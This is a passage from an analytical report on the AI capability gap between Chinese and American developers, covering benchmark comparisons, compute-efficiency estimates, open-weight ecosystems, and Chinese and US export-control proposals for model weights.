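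These estimates also compare different groups. Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, and CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. In early 2026 the choice of comparison made little difference, because the best open models were Chinese and China's closed models were no better than its open ones. The choice matters more around a launch, because Moonshot has recently sold access to its new models for more than a week before publishing the weights.

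### Near parity in October, 18 points behind in November

A Chinese model's position in Artificial Analysis' rankings can change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was third in July and ninth by September, after several American companies had released new models. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October and ranked fourth with a score of 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

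Willison notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that this score was two points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5, and that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 a month earlier. The gap, measured as the time since a closed model first reached the same score, was therefore about one month, or six weeks by the time Moonshot published the weights.

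Five weeks after the launch, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which is presumably why K3.1 Pro lost eight points. The new tests include some on which Chinese models do worse, and Anthropic had also released a better model. The two scores don't show how much each change contributed to the gap.

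Moonshot's own results, reproduced in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, make the sudden drop less surprising. K3.1 Pro nearly matched Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work (65.7 against 66.4), but got less than half of Opus 5.5's score on Program Bench (31.5 against 65.0). On the hardest version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, it scored 39.4, against 65.8 for GPT-6 Astra. An index will therefore show a smaller gap the more weight it gives to command-line work relative to expert knowledge.

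K3.1 Pro also ranked 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happens in users' real sessions, such as failed commands, complaints and corrections. That was the best position of any open model, but well below fourth.

The longest estimate of the gap is 12 to 18 months, which Liang Wenfeng gave at DeepSeek's investor meeting in May, according to unconfirmed minutes. He may have been including models that American companies were still developing, which no benchmark covers. He was also asking for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to exaggerate, but it would be odd for a founder to overstate his own company's weakness by a factor of three.

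The best-supported range for the gap in general ability in the first half of 2026 is six to eight months. This range agrees with Epoch AI's stricter calculation and with both of CAISI's assessments, which include private tests. The gap in late 2026 is less certain. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months if new safeguards against distillation hold Chinese developers back, but it bases this partly on Epoch AI's cyber result, which it treats as a measure of intelligence in general.

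### What efficiency does for leaders and followers

AI developers get more from each chip every year through better training methods and better data. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, first published in 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of this progress. More developers can afford a capability that used to require a very large budget, which they call the access effect, and each developer can get a better model from its existing budget, which they call the performance effect.

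Suppose a leader has 20 units of computing power and a follower has 1. A model that writes good programs takes 3 units to train, so only the leader can make one. Then a new method makes every unit four times as effective. The follower now has the equivalent of 4 units and can train the programming model. The leader has the equivalent of 80 and can train something that nobody could train before.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers with the most computing power will usually discover new capabilities first, and that others will reach them later as costs fall. Their theory predicts the pattern seen in the tests, where followers keep improving but stay behind. It also explains why people can look at the same Chinese model and disagree about whether China is catching up. The model gives customers who need it for programming a second supplier, even though researchers who watch the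 frontier see no change in China's distance from it.

The measured gap between two models can shrink if the test has a maximum score. Once both models solve every problem in a mathematics competition, their scores no longer show the effect of the leader's extra computing power.

### How fast the cost of a capability falls

The length of the delay depends on r, the factor by which the computing power needed for a given capability falls each year. Researchers disagree widely about how large r is.

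Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied language models from 2012 to 2023. In 2024 they estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes r about 3. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months puts r between 1.8 and 5.3. In 2025, Ho and others used the combined benchmark scores behind the ECI to estimate r at about 6. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how much less computing power later models need to match an earlier model's performance. His 2025 estimates of r included 16 and 60, depending on the data and method.

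The estimates differ partly because Ho's first study measured how well a model predicts text, while Scher's relied on benchmark scores. Scores can rise because a developer has prepared a model for the tests or trained it on a stronger model's answers. Such gains count as catching up, but the same steps would not help a leader advance the frontier. Reasoning models, which arrived in recent years, also raised scores greatly for little extra computing power. On Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 took only about a fifth more operations to train than V3, yet scored 142 to V3's 133. Developers may not find another such improvement every year.

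A single r may also be misleading. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most efficiency gains depend on scale. The improvements they tested on small models accounted for less than tenfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. If new methods work best in very large runs, leaders gain more from them than followers do.

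### The delay from having a twentieth of the computing power

Liang's reported figure of one-twentieth of the computing power makes it possible to calculate how far behind DeepSeek should be if efficiency were its only help. The company can match a leader's model once the computing power needed for it has fallen by a factor of 20. If that takes d years:

r^d = 20, so d = ln 20 / ln r

This assumes that DeepSeek's computing power stays the same while it waits, but the amount it uses for training has grown. Epoch AI estimates that training V4 Pro took about three times as many operations as training V3 did 16 months earlier, which means the number grew by a factor of 2.25 per year. At that growth rate, the delay is ln 20 / ln(2.25r).

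| r | Delay with constant computing power | Delay with 2.25-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 16 | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 | 0.7 years | 0.6 years |

A four-month gap would require an r of 8,000 (20³), or about 3,600 with growth. No published estimate is close to that, so efficiency alone can't explain a four-month gap between developers this unequal.

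The longer estimates of the gap are much easier to explain. Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months follows from his own figure of one-twentieth if r is between 7 and 20. CAISI's estimate of eight months fits the highest r without growth, or a somewhat lower r with growth.

### Smaller differences between training runs

The factor of 20 compares two companies' total chips. A leader uses many of its chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the two companies' training runs can differ by much less.

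CAISI found that V4 Pro performs like GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and V4 Pro 9.7 × 10²⁴, about 6.8 times fewer. DeepSeek released V4 eight and a half months after GPT-5, which implies that the compute needed for this level of performance fell by a factor (r) of about 15 per year. That is high but within the published range. If V4 had reached the same level after four months, r would have been over 300. V4's closeness to the frontier is therefore much less puzzling when a stricter test is used to measure its lag and the calculation uses the size of the actual training runs.

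The same calculation limits how much other causes, including the ecosystem, can have contributed. If general progress makes training six times as efficient each year, it accounts for a factor of 3.6 in eight and a half months. Other causes must then supply the remaining factor of 1.9, equal to about four months of general progress. If efficiency instead triples each year, the remaining factor is 3.1, or about a year of general progress. If it grows sixteenfold a year, nothing remains. Distillation, wide use and any other special help would together have brought V4 forward by between zero and about twelve months.

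These numbers are rough. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the result depends on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.5, released half a year after xAI's Grok 4, scored slightly higher with about 1/86 as many operations. Taken at face value, that gives an r of more than 3,000. A likelier explanation is that xAI used its computing power inefficiently, since GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the operations.

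General progress and the ecosystem also overlap. When Z.ai adopts a method that DeepSeek has published, the saving is counted in r even though it came from open release. So the remainder is an upper limit only for help that other developers did not get.

### Other explanations for the remainder

Distillation could explain much of what general efficiency does not. The House Homeland Security Committee goes further, arguing that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The size of the effect is unknown, but distillation is consistent with the test results. Chinese models come closest to the frontier in programming and mathematics, where good answers are easiest to collect.

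A follower also doesn't have to discover for itself what is possible. When OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could make a model reason at length, other developers knew that the approach was worth a large investment. DeepSeek published R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it still fell short. This knowledge spreads through product launches, so a developer can benefit from it without having any users of its own.

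Other advantages often credited to China seem to explain little. Qian examines several in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power does not replace missing chips. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Only about 1.1% of the web is Chinese text, so developers in both countries mostly pre-train on the same material.

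Qian also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training after pre-training will take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. This later training depends on expert-made data and practice environments, and China's industry for producing them is at a much earlier stage. If the estimate is right, comparisons based mainly on pre-training may understate the American advantage in the newest models.

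### Mistral and Llama

The history of open models offers a rough test of how much the ecosystem helps developers reach the frontier, because developers have differed in how widely their models were used and how many chips they had.

Mistral's models had the most derivatives in late 2023, and Meta's overtook them in 2024. Neither company faced export controls. Mistral had far less money than the American leaders, but Meta planned to own about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. If wide use greatly improved a developer's next model, Meta should have been ideally placed to benefit.

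Wide use did not bring Meta's Llama models to the frontier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of unusual programming tasks. That was in 2024, when Llama led in both downloads and derivatives. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in 2025, and Qwen overtook Llama soon afterwards.

Meta then returned with a closed model, Muse Spark. It scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's data in April 2026, about level with the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.5 points above the best open model of that month, Kimi K2.6. By then Llama's share of new derivatives had fallen sharply, but Meta had spent heavily on chips and hiring researchers.

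Meta's experience shows that a leading ecosystem is not enough to reach the frontier or stay there, even with ample chips, and that a developer can recover after losing most of its ecosystem. Llama might have been even weaker without the ecosystem, so Meta's experience doesn't rule out that it helped. Meta also had problems with management and research direction that outside use could not fix. And a company with hundreds of thousands of H100s may need outside help less than one with 20,000.

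### ByteDance and Alibaba's closed models

ByteDance keeps its flagship Doubao models closed, yet it has stayed close in capability to the Chinese laboratories that publish theirs. A Chinese developer can therefore reach that level without publishing its best model or having outsiders build on it.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, ByteDance can buy more chips than most of its Chinese competitors, and it gets first-party data from Doubao's many users in China. Second, ByteDance can read DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers. Its success suggests that a company can keep up without contributing to the technical commons, but we can't tell from it how ByteDance would do without the commons.

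Alibaba has both open and closed models, which allows a closer comparison. In April 2026, its closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored 150.2 on the ECI, while two open models from smaller companies, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, scored 151.6 and 149.9. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Alibaba had no measurable lead over either company, even though it had more chips, a closed flagship and the most widely adapted open models in the world.

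This is fairly strong evidence that wide use of a company's models does little to help that company reach the frontier, though it doesn't rule out a benefit shared by all Chinese developers.

### American open models

American developers of open-weight models can buy the best chips, but as a group they have had fewer users since 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

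OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, released in August 2025, is the main exception in popularity. It used about as much training compute as a Qwen3 model from the previous month (nearly 5 × 10²⁴ operations each), but scored 140.8 on the ECI, compared with 145.8 for the Qwen3 model. OpenAI had many more chips than it used for this model, but chose to release a small model and keep its best work closed. Its lower score therefore reflects a business decision more than a missing ecosystem.

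GPT-OSS is more useful for checking whether popularity predicts progress. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking moved the open-weight frontier forward in late 2025, but after a month had less than 5% as many downloads as GPT-OSS and 10% as many as DeepSeek's R1. Eight months later, Moonshot had the strongest open model. It can't have got there through feedback from a large number of downloads. However, K2 Thinking may have had many users on hosting services, and Moonshot could learn from its competitors' more popular models.

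In November 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released a small model, Inkling 2 Mini. It scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer with a much smaller following matched a model from one of the most popular families, though it did so several months later and had Alibaba's published work to learn from.

These comparisons are not proper experiments, because the developers differ in money, staff, strategy and chips as well as in how widely people use their models. They can also all read the same papers, so there is no Chinese laboratory outside the open ecosystem for comparison. The comparisons are evidence against a strong benefit to a developer from wide use of its own models, but they provide much less evidence about benefits that all developers share.

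### Is China catching up?

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Junyang (Justin) Lin, then still at Qwen, said the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years was "below 20 percent". He said that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of computing power to research on the next generation, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to meet current demand.

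Tang Jie of Z.ai doubted that China had narrowed the gap with the United States and warned that it might be growing. He said successful open releases had led some people to think China had pulled ahead. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days before, which gave him a reason to sound more confident.

Both spoke before Kimi K3 was released, and several observers now see the new Chinese models as a real change. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can handle many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that America's strategy of relying on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

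Lin and Tang were discussing who will produce the next frontier model, while Cloutier and colleagues were discussing what a customer can already do. Under Pilz, Heim and Brown's theory, both can be right. K3 was good enough for many paying customers in July but had fallen six places in the rankings by September. The China scholar Samm Sacks told The Korea Times that the gap was "narrow and fragile", which describes the rankings well but understates the gap on the private tests.

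Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence against Lin and Tang's view. Moonshot built it by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to K3, and it came within three points of the best American model on an independent index. If Chinese developers repeat that result with each new model, and on private tests as well, the pessimists will have been wrong. The developers may find that harder in 2027. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has already postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

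## Government rules that could strengthen or break the loop

The Chinese and American governments can both change what a Chinese developer gains from publishing its weights. China proposed export controls on AI models in October 2026. American lawmakers and officials have proposed restrictions on Chinese models, and US public money supports a few open alternatives.

### What China's draft covers

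China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The government added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says the draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

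The most important entry for open-weight models covers the core technology of large models, including weights, saved intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for more efficient training and inference. A model falls under the entry if it meets any of three tests. The counts in the table come from ChinaTalk (2026), which used Epoch AI's estimates.

| Test | Chinese models that met it by 20 October 2026 |
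|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations | None; the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| A place in the world's top ten at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

The shortage of chips keeps Chinese developers below the first threshold. Reaching it with 20,000 H100s would take nearly five months of training. The second threshold is easier to reach, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. Training such a model on 36 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the first threshold. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could avoid the rule by staying just below 2 trillion parameters.

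The third test is the vaguest, partly because the draft names no ranking organisation. A model can qualify through its overall performance, a special skill, its safety, its training efficiency or the number of requests it receives, so popularity alone could bring it under control. A new model has no record of use, but selling access before publishing the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, gives it time to enter a ranking.

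A separate entry concerns training data. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes the draft as restricting models that were trained on "important data" and also meet the size or ranking test. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (National Law Review, 2026) and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) treat the data as an independent ground for control. Their reading is more likely to be right because it follows the draft entry by entry. It implies that a small model trained on important data could need a licence, as could a very large one trained only on public web pages.

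China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft exempts a model if such data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions, including that the data have not substantially improved core research capabilities in their field and that the model does not reproduce them. If the limit is measured in tokens, a developer training on 36 trillion tokens could include up to 36 billion tokens of important data. Data that anyone can lawfully obtain don't count. Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, could not leave China at all.

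The data rules affect the industrial channel most. A developer that trains on sensitive records from factories, power grids or hospitals may get a better model for Chinese industry but find that model harder to publish. That would separate Luong's physical loop from the digital one.

### Publishing, selling and hosting

ITHome reproduces the Ministry of Commerce's answers explaining how the controls would apply to different ways of serving foreign users. National Law Review adds some details.

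| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment | Can the developer record use? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's API, app or website | No export licence | Yes |
| As a "lightweight" version on the user's device | No export licence, but the term has no definition yet | Usually not |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic | Yes |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence | Usually not |
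| As weights published for the first time | Automatic licence | Only in first-party use |
| As weights that are already public | No export licence | Only in first-party use |

The ministry says automatic licensing would allow an export almost as soon as the developer reports it. National Law Review notes that a first release would have to go through this procedure, because only technology that is already public is exempt. The ministry has not yet published the procedure or said exactly who qualifies.

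The draft restricts selling weights to one foreign company more tightly than publishing them for everyone. A developer could therefore publish a model first and make agreements with foreign hosts afterwards. Kimi K3's licence already lets Moonshot charge large hosts for weights that anyone can download, so Moonshot could publish first and still earn that income. A sale that included unpublished code or a private version of the model would still need a government licence.

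The same controls apply to some of the software and methods that developers now share, including ways of connecting and scheduling clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. DeepSeek could probably publish such work through the automatic procedure, but it would have to decide whether each program met the technical thresholds. Even a quick approval adds legal work and gives officials a chance to object.

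### Registration before the rules are final

A registration requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must register before exporting any technology in the draft, and the rule also covers exports already under way. Transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes to foreign control all require registration. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the company must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the export's value.

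Registration is a filing and does not require the ministry's approval. It is less clear whether a company has to register an open release. ChinaTalk notes that the form has a field for exports without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. On 20 November, Akin still considered it unsettled which activities companies must register.

Registration has not stopped large releases. In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is a single case, and companies have a reason to hurry, because weights that are public before the final rules take effect will be exempt.

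The consultation ended on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the draft as a routine exercise of a sovereign right that leaves most AI technology free to export. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal, so the final thresholds could differ.

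The rule on foreign control affects funding and talent. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk expects similar sales to require an export licence in future, even if the company has moved abroad. The rule keeps expertise under Chinese control but also removes one way for founders and investors to sell their shares, which may make investors less willing to back new companies.

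### Would the draft move users to hosted services?

Access through an API or app would need no export licence, so the draft might push foreign users towards the developer's own service. According to National Law Review, companies outside China may also find a hosted-service contract easier to carry out than one that requires delivery of the weights. If users moved, the developer would receive more usage data and revenue, and rivals would have fewer new weights to build on. In the feedback calculation, g would rise and h would fall.

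The draft is unlikely to have much of this effect while automatic licences are easy to get, because a developer that can publish after a short filing has little reason to change its strategy. If the ministry delayed or refused licences, developers would need many more chips to serve the same number of users. By the earlier formula, serving 1 trillion tokens a day with a model that has 95 billion active parameters would take about 7,300 H100s at 30% utilisation, more than a third of DeepSeek's reported stock of H-series chips.

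Serving those users from abroad wouldn't solve the problem. China's draft allows automatic licences for a developer's own foreign cloud, but the American rule on remote access limits how many advanced chips that cloud can use without an American licence. Together, the two rules would leave the developer with servers in China, a small foreign cloud or scarce non-American chips.

Many foreign users would also refuse to move, because they don't want to send their data to China. Without the newest Chinese weights, they could stay with an older version or choose another developer's open model. Strict controls would therefore probably reduce use more than they increased the data reaching the developer.

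### Beijing's support for open source

China's Ministry of Commerce considered stricter measures in July 2026. It met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including closed and unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report in 世界新聞網's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*. The Financial Times reported that officials were considering banning foreign downloads of model weights while still allowing use through the cloud. Some companies warned that the stricter proposals could slow Chinese AI and make it less competitive, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸將嚴控AI技術出口 研議限制模型訓練關鍵數據轉移至海外*, which relays the Financial Times report.

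Xi Jinping publicly supported open source the same month. The October draft reconciles the two positions by requiring a licence only for the most capable models and promising quick approval if the developer publishes the weights. Cheung and Wang call this tiered governance.

Tiered release suits how people use these models. Most downloads are of small models, so a 2-trillion-parameter limit would leave most of the ecosystem untouched. The government could still block the export of a model that was unusually good at attacking computer systems. It could also withhold a model that American competitors would learn a great deal from, which would reduce h. Alibaba already uses a form of tiered release for commercial reasons.

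Smaller developers have more to lose from a late refusal, which could leave Moonshot or Z.ai without the customers and investors that a release would attract. Before foreign companies build a product on the current version of a model, they also need to know whether the next one will be available. More models will cross the size threshold each year unless the government raises it. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue but has not said how quickly.

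### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models in general. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would keep federal agencies from using AI made in China and several other countries, with some exceptions. A much broader bill by Senator Josh Hawley from the same year would prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened individual developers with sanctions over distillation.

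Banning Chinese models in government would do Chinese developers little harm, because few agencies would send them data or pay them anyway. It would protect sensitive systems from hidden faults and dependence on a foreign supplier. A general ban would also remove the models from American hosting services and commercial products. The developers would lose licence fees and some recognition, but very little usage data, because American hosts already keep those records.

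Such a ban would hurt American companies more directly. Cursor could not have built Composer 2 on Kimi, and many start-ups would have to pay more for closed models. In the feedback calculation, a ban would lower h as well as g, because Americans would stop building on Chinese weights. The gap between the two countries' best models could even shrink if American developers had been gaining more from those weights than Chinese developers gained from American users.

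Security is therefore a stronger argument for a general ban than technological competition. A company might install a model with a hidden weakness, or build so much on a Chinese model family that it couldn't easily switch if relations worsened. But a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can test them and keep them offline, and no foreign supplier can shut them down. The risk is greater when a company uses a Chinese developer's own service, because the developer receives the company's data.

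A milder option is to require labelling. Under such a rule, users of Composer 2 would have known from the start that it was built on Kimi. Customers with sensitive work could then avoid such products while others kept using them. The rule would be hard to apply to models that combine several others or were trained only on another model's outputs, and it might also give Chinese developers free advertising.

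The Entity List has little effect on the spread of weights. The Commerce Department added Z.ai to the list in January 2025. This restricts what American companies may supply to Z.ai, but it does not forbid Americans to use its models, which The Straits Times reports are available through Amazon Web Services. Financial sanctions would be stronger, because they could stop American hosts from paying a Chinese developer or signing a contract with it.

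### Why published weights are hard to control

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight. It fits on an ordinary drive, and a fast office connection can download it in about three hours. Once thousands of people have copies, removing the original from Hugging Face leaves those copies in place. People can also rename a copy, compress it or train it further, which may make its origin difficult to prove.

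American export law would do little to help the government restrict Chinese models, because it regulates what leaves the United States, and an American who downloads Qwen is bringing a file in. The law also generally excludes information that is freely available to the public. The government would need other powers, such as the Commerce Department's authority over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used against the Russian software company Kaspersky in 2024. Sanctions law has an exception for informational materials, which courts relied on in 2020 to block the first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether that exception covers model weights is untested.

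In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that China's draft now uses. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A strong open release, even a Chinese one, would therefore have reduced the number of closed models that needed an export licence.

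Extending that rule to open weights would have stopped Chinese developers from starting with an American model, as many did with Llama. It would also have left foreign users with even fewer American models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, studied the question in 2024, found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

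Closed models are much easier to control than open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once the weights are published. In June 2026, according to 世界新聞網, the US government tried to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. It asked Anthropic to suspend its service worldwide because the company could not immediately verify users' nationality. Anthropic reopened Fable to the public after changing its safeguards.

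Governments can still restrict large-scale use of a published model. A trillion-parameter model needs expensive chips, which most companies rent from a few cloud providers. Officials can inspect those providers, forbid them to offer a model, or limit their payments to its developer. Such rules would reduce commercial use, but they would have little effect on small models run on laptops and none on what competitors had already learned from a published paper.

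### Public money for American open models

Washington could help American developers offer better models instead of restricting Chinese ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. The next month, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million, about half from each, to support the Allen Institute for AI's work on open models for science. Private investors have spent more. Reflection AI, a start-up that plans to publish large models, raised $2 billion in October 2025.

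These sums can pay for good models but not for many attempts at the frontier. At $3 an hour, $152 million would rent enough H100 time for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly five training runs the size of Qwen3-Max's. The same money would cover about a seventh of a run the size of Grok 4's, and the Allen Institute also has to pay for staff, data and experiments. Lambert's ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, has called for laboratories with at least 10,000 advanced chips each. Renting 10,000 chips at the same rate would cost about $260 million a year.

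The popularity of GPT-OSS 120B and the speed with which users moved from Mistral to Llama to Qwen suggest that such spending could win back users. Customers who avoid Chinese suppliers are also waiting for an alternative.

But American open models would also help Chinese developers, who could download them on the day of release and learn from the training methods. The Allen Institute also publishes its data and code, which makes its models more useful to researchers everywhere, including in China. The effect of public funding on the American lead depends on whether Chinese developers lose more from having fewer users than they gain from free American research. They seem to get little from the use of their models, so they could easily gain more than they lose. Public funding therefore makes more sense as a way to give users a choice than as a way to widen the lead.

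### Countries that build on Chinese weights

Other countries often choose Chinese weights because they can adapt them to their own languages. AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, built earlier versions of its SEA-LION model for Southeast Asian languages on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025, it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The Tokyo company ABEJA has also published Japanese models based on Qwen.

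Projects like these can benefit the base model's developer. AI Singapore, for example, worked with Alibaba and contributed regional data, which could help Alibaba improve later Qwen models in languages that are rare on the web. Most companies that fine-tune a model privately don't share anything comparable.

China's draft would not affect the weights these projects already use, but it could affect the next version. The current base models are small and public, and Alibaba can't revoke the licences for existing copies. A bank in Tokyo that needs to run a trillion-parameter model on its own machines would be more exposed than AI Singapore, because the largest models are the most likely to need a licence under the draft.

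A country could train its own small base model at a moderate cost. Pre-training a model with 32 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 million H100-hours, or $14 million at $3 an hour. The country would also need training data, experienced researchers and money for failed experiments. Training a model to compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost far more, so most countries have to rely on foreign developers for the strongest models.

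Switching to American closed models would replace one dependence with another, as Anthropic's interruption in June showed. 경향신문's *미국에 이어 중국도 AI 모델 제한 검토?* reports that the American order and China's July discussions increased interest in national AI models. Naver Cloud, a South Korean company, partnered with France's Mistral that July to develop AI for manufacturing. KAIST professor Lim Kyung-tae told the newspaper that he expected more Chinese developers to close their most advanced models, which could create a market for South Korean companies that help other countries build their own.

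China also wants to keep such countries as users. The Ministry of Commerce promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing has promoted. If it keeps that promise, a country's access to the best Chinese weights could depend partly on its relations with Beijing. Japan would then have more reason than most countries to keep copies of the models it uses and maintain a second supplier.
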